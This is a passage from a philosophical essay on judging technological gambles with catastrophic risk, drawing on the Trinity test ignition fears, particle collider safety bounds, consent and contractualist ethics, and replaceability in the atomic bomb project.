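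The largest difference is that Gauguin would be alive to regret a failure, whereas only survivors can look back and judge a gamble with extinction. Suppose that 100 civilisations each take a 50% risk of extinction. About 50 survive, and the historians of all 50 can write that the gamble ended well. If the risk had been 1%, about 99 would survive, and their historians could all write the same thing. We therefore can't tell from their agreement on the outcome whether the gamble was wise. (Survivors can still estimate the risk from other evidence, and the dispute about the anthropic shadow is about whether survival biases those estimates.) If these historians are like the students in the experiments, they will also think better of the decision because it ended well.

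Survivors may also have personal reasons to approve. People who owe their existence to the industrial revolution may be unable to wish it had never happened. But someone whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad to be alive and still think the war that created the camp was wrong.

### Judging a choice from each possible future

Hansson proposes *hypothetical retrospection*, in which a person making a choice imagines several ways the future could go and asks, from the standpoint of each, whether the choice was morally acceptable. They judge it using only the knowledge and values they have when choosing.

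Hansson describes a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the alarm, because a fire was possible and the alarm might have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may wish they had bought a far more expensive sprinkler system. But they may be able to defend not buying one, because a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments. In both cases, the owner can defend the choice by pointing to what could have happened but did not.

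The rule is to choose an option that is acceptable from the viewpoint of every future. If there is no such option, the rule is to choose the one that is least unacceptable in the future where it is hardest to defend. In symbols, if f(a, v) is how unacceptable option *a* looks from viewpoint *v*, the choice is the *a* whose maximum f(a, v) across all *v* is smallest.

Nuclear power is an example. *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, an essay from the early decades of the industry, reports that demonstration plants for dealing with the waste were already running and that salt mines seemed suitable for final disposal, but that disposal on a very large scale would need further development. The table is for a hypothetical government choosing in the early 1970s. Its scores, from 0 (fully acceptable) to 10, are only illustrative.

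| Choice | Future in which it is hardest to defend | What people already knew | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build reactors quickly and deal with the waste later | Waste leaks into drinking water | Large-scale disposal needed more work | 6 |
| Build reactors only as fast as disposal methods prove themselves | An accident forces a town to evacuate | Accidents were possible, but coal smoke was already killing people | 3 |
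| Keep burning coal | Smoke kills thousands while other countries run reactors safely | London's smog of 1952 had killed thousands | 5 |

With these scores, the government should build reactors slowly. If a reactor then had an accident, critics could fairly blame the government for any failure to prepare, but not for failing to predict that this reactor would fail. They would also have to be careful about judging the decision by what we now know about climate change, one of the main objections to coal today. Scientists had raised the possibility by the early 1970s, but the evidence was much weaker then.

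Hansson argues that the imaginary journey is useful even though people finish it with the same knowledge and values they started with, because picturing a particular disaster makes them think more seriously and can change their decision. This is plausible, and picturing disasters would also help correct for outcome bias, because people would consider the bad outcomes that could have happened as well as the one that did.

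Hypothetical retrospection gives less guidance on how unlikely a disaster must be before people may accept the risk. Hansson allows probabilities to affect each judgment but gives no formula, so two people could agree on all the facts and still give different scores. Hansson also expects the far future to matter little in most cases, because the effects of different choices become harder to tell apart over time. Extinction is an exception, since its effects are permanent. Nobody would be left to look back on it, but Hansson suggests imagining a judge with the same moral standards as the person who made the choice, which allows the method to cover extinction too.

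*Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson 2011) uses the method as the last of five steps for judging dangers that are merely possible. The earlier steps include looking for possible effects that support different conclusions, checking them against science, and testing whether the arguments on the two sides are symmetrical. A danger deserves more attention if it is new, could spread without limit in space or time, or interferes with complex systems.

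### Consequences nobody can foresee

A further problem with the fact-relative standard is that nobody knows what most of an act's consequences are. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, explains that on a standard version of consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best consequences, including those in the very long term. In Greaves's example, helping a stranger across the road leads to a tyranny a century later, and any small kindness could turn out the same way. The philosopher James Lenman treats such *cluelessness* about consequences as an objection to consequentialism itself.

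Inventions are especially hard to judge by how they turned out. James Watt improved the steam engine about 250 years ago. If humanity can expect another 8,000 centuries, as in the earlier example of a short period of danger followed by lasting safety, people have seen about 0.03% of the time in which the steam engine could have effects. They also don't know how history would have gone without it. If long-run effects matter most, nobody can yet say whether Watt's work was right in the fact-relative sense.

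A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Someone who helps a stranger across the road has no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future peacemaker, so they should consider only the effects they can foresee. In a later paper on cluelessness, Greaves accepts this for simple cases but argues that it fails when people have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. This is true of most powerful technologies. Faster progress might shorten the time humanity spends in danger or leave it too little time to test what it builds, and these arguments don't cancel out just because they conflict. Cluelessness can therefore affect the evidence-relative verdict too, but there it is a reason to be cautious about harsh judgments rather than to give up on judgment, since someone in 1925 could know that lead was poisoning refinery workers without knowing anything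 about the year 3000.

People who don't think the distant future matters much can reach a verdict before history ends. If only the effects on people alive at the time and their children count, historians could judge the steam engine now, though they would still have to estimate what would have happened without it.

If a technology killed everyone, there would be much less uncertainty about its long-run effects, because nobody would live afterwards. It would have been a mistake in the fact-relative sense if humanity would otherwise have had a long and good future, but nobody would be alive to judge it. Survivors can call a technology a success, but they can't be sure while it might still destroy them.

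### What today's risk estimates can change

Estimates of the present risk, such as the range of 1% to 20% for this century, can change how likely it is that past choices were right in the fact-relative sense. Suppose an invention was a mistake in this sense only if it causes extinction, and the chance of that is 10%. The invention is then 90% likely to have been right. Taking the risk may still have been reckless, just as Jill would be reckless to prescribe drug B even if she were 90% sure it was the cure. It may therefore be true both that the invention will probably turn out well and that nobody should have taken the risk.

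The same estimates don't directly change the evidence-relative verdict. If new research doubled the estimated risk from nuclear weapons, that would not make the decisions of 1945 any more careless. The verdict could change if a newly opened archive showed that officials had seen a warning and ignored it, or if other evidence showed that they could easily have discovered the danger. Some of the reasoning behind today's worries was available early on. Russell and Einstein publicly warned of possible extinction in 1955, so governments that went on building hydrogen bombs after that could not claim that nobody had raised the possibility.

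New evidence also applies to every later decision to continue using a technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Midgley, who had died thirty years earlier, was no more to blame than before, but manufacturers now had to justify continued production in light of the warning. Likewise, today's nuclear-armed governments inherited their arsenals from people who knew less about the danger, but they choose to keep them knowing the current estimates.

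## Whether it can be right to put everyone at risk

The makers of leaded petrol endangered workers, drivers and neighbours, but nobody in the 1920s thought the fuel might end the human race. By contrast, the physicists who prepared the first atomic test, in July 1945, had asked whether the explosion might kill everyone on Earth, and had concluded that it would not. To judge them by the evidence they had, we need to know how good their reasons for that conclusion were. We also need to ask whether even very good reasons would have entitled a few people to decide for everybody else.

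### The fear that the air would burn

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, the energy they released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe did the first check and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". By then Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, had already gone to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan.

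Emil Konopinski later did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos, and by the night of the Trinity test the fear had become a joke. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, the Los Alamos historian Carr (2021) writes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, was displeased at first but later decided that the betting had calmed people's nerves. But James Conant, one of the senior officials watching, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted so much longer than he had expected.

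The best-known calculation is in a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if the burning air gained energy faster than it lost it. Fusing nuclei release energy, but hot electrons radiate it away, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the physics was uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees it was less than a factor of three. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a million kilograms of bomb material, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

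The report left open the possibility that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than assumed, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They also finished the report in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier one in 1943, but historians cannot assume it was as thorough. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

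We now know that there was no danger. In 1979 two American physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons of TNT, and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. Trinity's yield was about a fortieth of one megaton.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton supposedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The story is doubtful. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the conversation took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan also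 gives a different number, one in three million.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, is more inclined to believe Buck. Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's fate, but can't see how anyone could have calculated such a figure. The surviving report contains no probability, and Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton must have made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

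Whatever Compton said, the figure is useful for asking what such a limit would mean. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A risk of three in a million that all of them would die amounts to

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 ≈ 7,000 expected deaths.

If the limit was one in three million, the result is about 770. Both numbers are averages over many imaginary repetitions of the test. They are not predictions, because the test would have killed either everyone or, in this way, nobody.

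The Second World War killed more than seven thousand people on an average day, so someone who cared only about people then alive could accept the risk if the test was likely to shorten the war by even a few days. But Kent also roughly estimates the future lives at stake, assuming that ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. That comes to 10^17 lives, and a three-in-a-million risk of losing them is an expected loss of 300 billion. No wartime benefit comes close to that, so whether the risk was acceptable depends almost entirely on whether those future lives count.

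Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this rules out any risk, even one of three in a million. The two remarks are consistent only if Compton thought of a risk that small as practically zero, as most people do when only their own life is at stake.

### The safety of particle colliders

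Physicists faced the question again in 1999, before they switched on a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that it might produce a speck of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that would convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory alone. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If strange matter formed easily in space, it would also make stars explode more often than astronomers observe.

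This evidence puts an upper limit on the risk, much as the fossil record does for natural extinction. Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Evidence for the limit | Highest chance of destroying the Earth in ten years of operation | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival, on the least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
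| The rate at which stars explode | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon's survival, on the most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The second group called its limit of 1 in 50 million "safe and stringent". Kent disagrees. Multiplying that probability by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths, and Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. In Kent's view, a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But nobody can say whether 1 in 50 million is a low risk without some way of weighing the probability by what might be lost.

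Kent also found plain mistakes. The second group wrote that its limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first group's report originally described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". The group removed the phrase after Kent objected, but as far as Kent knows, Brookhaven never asked the government to reapprove the collider based on the revised report.

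These limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The evidence is consistent with zero risk, which is what current physics implies. Kent argues that if a limit is the only reassurance people have, they should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

British rules on radioactive waste aimed to keep the yearly risk below one in a million for the most exposed group, typically a few to a few hundred people. Kent calculates that protecting the whole population as carefully would require keeping the yearly risk of global catastrophe far below one in 10^15, or one in 10^22 if future generations count.

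Some laboratory officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that unavoidable dangers don't justify adding avoidable ones. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway, but a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

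Kent's strictest limits are harder to defend. Basic research sometimes leads to discoveries that save many lives, and the chance that a collider will one day help to save humanity could easily be greater than one in 10^15. Kent accepts that this could justify running the collider, though it would show that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. The objection doesn't affect the argument about 120 deaths, since people who would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for the collider have already weighed its benefits.

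### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When physicists calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, they mean that this is the chance if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that the possibility of a mistake can matter much more than the calculated risk. The full probability of the disaster is

(chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

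Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The chance of both is then one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know lives are at stake. One of the Brookhaven arguments had about thirty steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of failing. That argument did contain a flaw. It left out the anthropic shadow, an error that Tegmark and Bostrom found and corrected after the collider had been running for five years.

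Such mistakes also happen in physics when the stakes are high, as in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Fallout from the unexpectedly large explosion reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the general theory well but left the lithium reaction out of their model, and even the most careful arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

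Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could have made a similar mistake, and their remark about a more complicated way of burning shows that they knew it. If we use the same one in a thousand figures for the Trinity calculation, the chance of disaster is one in a million, or 2,300 expected deaths. That is not far below the limit attributed to Compton, even though the calculation implied that there was no danger. But these figures are only guesses, and the true chance of a fatal mistake may have been much lower, because Bethe, Konopinski and others had checked the idea separately and exaggerated the danger to allow for what they didn't know.

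*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a more extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a dangerous black hole at less than one in 10^40. No human argument is that reliable. The danger would be negligible if the physics were right, but the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the physics is wrong.

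Using several independent arguments is the best protection against an error in any one of them. In the safety case for the Geneva collider, Mangano and a colleague argued first that any black holes it produced would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, there were reasons to think the black holes would keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped inside the Earth and other bodies. If that was also wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so the true chance is higher, but it is still much lower than for any one alone. Ord and colleagues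 still thought that the safety report should not be the final word, and they also recommended having one team assess the risk while another looks for faults in the assessment.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

The discussion so far has treated the problem as one of adding up expected harm. But even if Compton really had believed the risk was just under three in a million, and had been right that the benefits outweighed it, many people would still object that neither he nor the American government had any right to take that chance with the lives of people in Brazil or India, who knew nothing about it.

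The people who lived near the test site were not asked either, and they faced a much more realistic danger. Carr describes how the army prepared for heavy fallout, with 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles standing by to evacuate them. They would have been told, falsely, in a prepared press release that an ammunition dump containing gas shells had blown up. The organisers delayed the test by an hour and a half because rain could have brought down dangerous amounts of radioactive dust. So they took the neighbours' safety seriously, but didn't let them judge the danger for themselves.

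van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, lists the main tests that philosophers have proposed for imposing a risk on others. The table applies several of them to a secret risk of three in a million to everyone alive.

| A risk is acceptable if | Applied to the secret risk |
|---|---|
| its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms | It could pass if only people then alive count |
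| the people exposed have agreed to it after being told about it | It fails |
| it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed | It passes for some people at most |
| any harm can be reversed, repaired or compensated | It fails |
| it doesn't give one party arbitrary power over another's safety | It fails |

The consent test can't be right as it stands, because no government could get the agreement of 2.3 billion people, and one person's refusal could stop anything. It would also forbid ordinary driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. The third test, which comes from Hansson, allows driving because pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and the same rules apply to everybody. Trinity was not part of any such exchange, and a Brazilian farmer had no comparable right to put the physicists at risk.

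Rights-based theories run into a similar difficulty. If everyone has a right not to be killed, a right not to be exposed to large risks of death is more plausible than a right against every such risk, which would make it wrong to leave the house with a cold. But a right against large risks needs a threshold. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, reports that American regulators often intervene when a private company's activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The limit attributed to Compton allows three times that chance of killing everyone. Yet government laboratories mostly decide for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough, and almost no court will review the decision. One American law allows people to claim damages after an accident, but nobody could make a claim if the accident killed everyone.

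*Contractualists*, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, say that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They disagree about whether to consider people's objections before or after the outcome is known. On the *ex ante* version, each person can object only to the risk they face before the outcome is known. The world's death rate in 1945 was about 2% a year, so an extra risk of three in a million was about the same as the average risk of dying in an hour and twenty minutes of ordinary life. Anyone who stood to gain even slightly from an earlier peace would have had little reason to object.

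On the *ex post* version, people's objections depend on how they would fare in the end, so somebody who dies has a very strong objection however unlikely the death was. If the possible victims' objections always counted in full, almost everything would be forbidden, including air travel. So contractualists who prefer this version usually weight the objections by the chance that there will be any victims.

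That has a strange result when everyone shares the same fate. A gas that gave each person the same three in a million chance of death as Trinity, but independently of everyone else, would almost certainly kill about 7,000 people, whose objections would count in full. Trinity had a 99.9997% chance of leaving nobody with anything to object to. The *ex post* version makes the gas much harder to justify, while the *ex ante* version treats the two alike. But most people would say that Trinity was the worse gamble, because it could have ended the human race.

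Theories built on individual complaints explain well what is wrong with deciding in secret for people who get no say, but they are poor at explaining why it is worse to risk everyone together. No individual's complaint gets stronger when the rest of humanity is in the same danger.

### Jonas and the ban on staking humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity. He accepted that every action involves some gambling with other people's interests, and that a political leader may even stake a nation's future in an emergency to save it from something worse. But he held that although individuals may perhaps give up their own lives, humanity has no right to commit suicide, and no leader can assume its agreement. He added that people don't need the improvements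 progress brings in the way they need to exist. Jonas therefore thought that where a technology could have enormous effects, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success.

On this view, the size of each person's risk does not matter. Jonas would probably have agreed with the remark about Nazi slavery, because people can free themselves from a tyranny as long as some are alive.

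An obvious objection to forbidding all risk is that every action carries some. Jonas partly avoids this objection, because his ban applies only to risks to humanity as a whole, which driving a car doesn't create. But nobody can prove that any new experiment is completely safe, since the proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues discuss the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that this would somehow destroy the world, but it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out when someone can describe how the disaster could happen, as Teller did in 1942.

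*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry, known as "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities of huge disasters count, anyone could stop anything by inventing a large enough disaster. Part of the answer is to consider who is giving the warning. A warning from a physicist designing the bomb deserves investigation, even if the same warning from a stranger may not.

Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, proposes a more moderate rule along these lines. If scientifically based scenarios suggest that an activity could threaten future people's ability to meet their basic physical needs, people should avoid the activity, make the harm less likely, or leave their descendants the means to deal with it. Someone who knowingly ignores such a danger is reckless even if nothing goes wrong. But Ekeli allows other important considerations, including the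 urgent needs of people alive now, to outweigh the rule.

A strict ban also gives no answer when every option puts humanity at risk. If testing a weapon carried a three in a million chance of extinction, and leaving it untested carried a ten in a million chance, the ban would rule out both. Choosing the smaller risk is sensible, but it replaces the ban with a rule to make extinction as unlikely as possible, whatever else is lost. That rule is too strict as well. It would require people to give up a medicine that saved a million lives a year if it raised the chance of extinction by one in 10^20. Even with Kent's 10^17 future lives, that added risk is an expected loss of a thousandth of one life.

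A strong presumption against risking humanity's existence remains plausible. Anyone who wants to take that risk needs a much better reason than greater wealth or knowledge, and has to show that refusing would not be more dangerous. The presumption also has to cover everyone who might take similar risks, because a limit that seems harmless for one experiment may be far too high as a general rule. If scientists ran ten experiments a year, each with a three in a million chance of ending the world, the total risk would be about 0.3% a century, thirty times Ord's estimate of all natural risk.

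By this standard, going ahead with Trinity was defensible if the physicists had good grounds to think that ignition was impossible, and they probably did. If they had believed the risk was nearly three in a million, they would have needed to show that abandoning the test was at least as dangerous for humanity as a whole. Losing a war is not necessarily that dangerous. In either case, people with no stake in the project should have checked the calculation. Wartime secrecy made that difficult, but a few outside physicists could have been sworn to secrecy, as hundreds of others were.

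### People who exist because of the choice

Everyone the Trinity test could have killed was already alive or about to be born. But many technological choices put much later generations at risk, which raises a puzzle that Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*.

Parfit illustrates the *non-identity problem* with a community that adopts a "Risky Policy" on energy. The policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next century, but they have to bury nuclear waste where an earthquake might one day release it. Many centuries later an earthquake does, and the radiation kills thousands of people. By then the policy has affected where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so none of the victims would have been born under the safe policy. If their lives were worth living despite ending early, the Risky Policy was not worse for them.

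Nuclear arsenals present the same problem. A woman born in 1990 to parents who met while working at a missile factory would not exist if nobody had built nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war kills her in 2060, it is hard for her to say that the decisions to build them in the 1940s made her worse off, because without them she would not have had those seventy years of life.

Parfit did not conclude that the Risky Policy was acceptable, because he thought a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. His principle was that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. The deaths therefore count against the policy regardless of who dies. But the principle doesn't cover extinction, which reduces the number of people who ever live. Counting that loss requires the impersonal view or something like Jonas's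 position. Jonas held that the duty to keep humanity going is owed to no particular future person, so it doesn't matter that different choices would lead to different people.

Some philosophers answer instead that the victims have a right not to be killed by other people's waste, and that this right can be violated without making the victims worse off overall. Giving a child life doesn't permit parents to endanger the child later. The comparison is imperfect, because parents can have a child without endangering it, whereas Parfit's community could not have had those descendants without the policy. Parfit also pointed out that people who are glad to be alive might waive the right if they could. But others might not, and the community can't ask them.

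The non-identity problem therefore weakens later generations' complaint that their ancestors' choice harmed them, but it doesn't make the choice right. It also applies only to the original decision. The woman born in 1990 may exist because the missile factory was built, but she would exist whether or not the missiles were kept in service this year. If they kill her, everyone who could have dismantled them during her lifetime and chose not to will have harmed her.

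## Whether anyone could have chosen otherwise

In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism working in England, told the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible. People later asked Frisch why he hadn't dropped the idea and said nothing. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes his answer that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists were very probably working on it already.

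This is a version of the *replaceability argument*, which has three premises:

1. The technology was coming anyway.
2. If one person or country had refused to develop it, little would have changed.
3. Someone worse might have developed it first.

The second and third premises can both be true only if they are about different people or groups. If Frisch's silence could have given Hitler the bomb, then his decision to speak made a large difference, and he can't say that it hardly mattered. But one physicist may have been easy to replace, even though only the Allied project as a whole could have beaten a German one.

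### How much of the bomb was inevitable

The basic physics would not have stayed hidden for long. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. After the news spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised within about a week of one another that a chain reaction might be possible. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, quotes the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, who thought scientists in the United States would have found fission within weeks if the Germans had kept it secret.

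The date still depended a lot on chance. Fermi's team had split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and physicists ignored a chemist, Ida Noddack, who suggested the right explanation that year. The American programme later took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. If Fermi had understood his results, a government that worked as fast could have had the bomb by about 1941.

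Building the bomb also took an enormous effort. All five major powers in the war began nuclear research, but only the United States built the factories, which employed about 125,000 people at their peak. Even there the project nearly stalled. By early 1941 the American uranium committee had concluded that a bomb was possible but unlikely to be ready soon. British scientists thought it would be much easier to build, but the committee's chairman filed their report away without showing it to his colleagues. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and his visit helped to persuade Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research. Wellerstein doubts that the United States would otherwise have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. Ord likewise thinks that some individuals may have moved the date by a year or more.

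Ord and Wellerstein disagree about how much Leo Szilard mattered. In 1939 Szilard drafted Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and Ord gives him the largest role in getting the American government involved. Wellerstein says in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the letter led only to a modest research committee, and that a similar one would probably have appeared anyway. Ord's own figures support Wellerstein's view, because the government spent only $15 million in the three years after the letter and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

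Without the war, governments might have waited years before paying for a weapon that nobody was sure would work. They probably wouldn't have waited forever, because the bomb would have kept getting cheaper. Soon after the war, small teams built centrifuges that separated bomb-grade uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods. The Soviet Union was the most likely alternative builder, but its programme depended partly on the American one. It expanded the programme after learning of American progress and again after Hiroshima, and its spies supplied many of the details.

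So the first premise is plausible if it means that someone would eventually have built a bomb, but not if it means by 1945. Even a delay can save many lives. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.45% a year, the average from the earlier example of eighty years without one, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. Each year of delay then saves 450,000 lives on average, unless it also postpones the time when nuclear weapons stop being dangerous.

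### What Szilard's secrecy achieved

Szilard tried to control who learned about the bomb. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later gave it to the British navy to keep it secret. Wellerstein, who calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", says Szilard didn't expect a patent to stop the Germans and mainly wanted to interest British officials. They had little reason to be interested, because Szilard didn't know about fission and planned to start his experiments with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table.

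In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In April it published measurements showing that each split uranium atom releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting about fission. This kind of secrecy is fragile because everyone has to cooperate. If ten teams each have a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

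Szilard had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet scientists published correct figures for graphite in a leading journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so Fermi's paper might have made no difference. The secrecy also led Soviet physicists to guess in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known names had vanished from the journals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Grace's study of Szilard, which found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best.

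### The fear of a German bomb

The third premise, that someone worse might come first, was the main reason many scientists joined. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. The fear was reasonable because Germany had started early and had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long and gave the work a low priority.

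The writer Peter Watson concludes that nobody ever needed to build nuclear weapons, according to Green Left's *We could have been nuke-free* (2019), a sympathetic review of his book. That judgment is fact-relative, meaning that it depends on facts people in 1942 did not have. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have been ten times as bad as the arms race an Allied bomb was likely to start. The Allied project was then worth the risk if it reduced the chance of a German monopoly by more than ten percentage points. In 1942 it was easy to believe that it did. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was going nowhere, but General Groves would not rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 American investigators reached the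 same conclusion after studying captured documents. From then on, fear of Germany could hardly justify continuing the Allied project.

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, acted on this. He had come to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He easily refuted it, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

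Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Of these reasons, only the hope of saving lives could justify the work morally. It's a separate argument from the fear of Hitler, because Japan had no prospect of building a bomb in time.

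### Responsibility when somebody else would have done it

Rotblat's departure almost certainly did not delay the bomb, since between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on it. If outcomes are all that matter, he achieved very little by leaving, at least in 1944. (He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.)

Bernard Williams imagined a similar case in which George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams objected that this overlooks the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by showing that the client would otherwise have hired someone else.

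The excuse also fails when many people use it at once. Suppose a weapons project needs 60 physicists and 100 are willing to join. Each can truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing, but if 41 refuse, the project stops. Rotblat's resignation could have changed the outcome mainly by prompting others to resign, so it mattered that he had to keep his reasons to himself.

Some people were also much harder to replace than others. Ord thinks the Americans probably could not have finished the plutonium bomb in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Unlike a technician at a uranium plant, these three could not reasonably claim to have made no difference to the date.

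So replaceability greatly reduces the harm that most individuals caused, but doesn't by itself make it right to take part. The danger that a worse developer would build the technology is a better argument because it gives a positive reason to join, though only while that danger lasts.

### What the American government could have done

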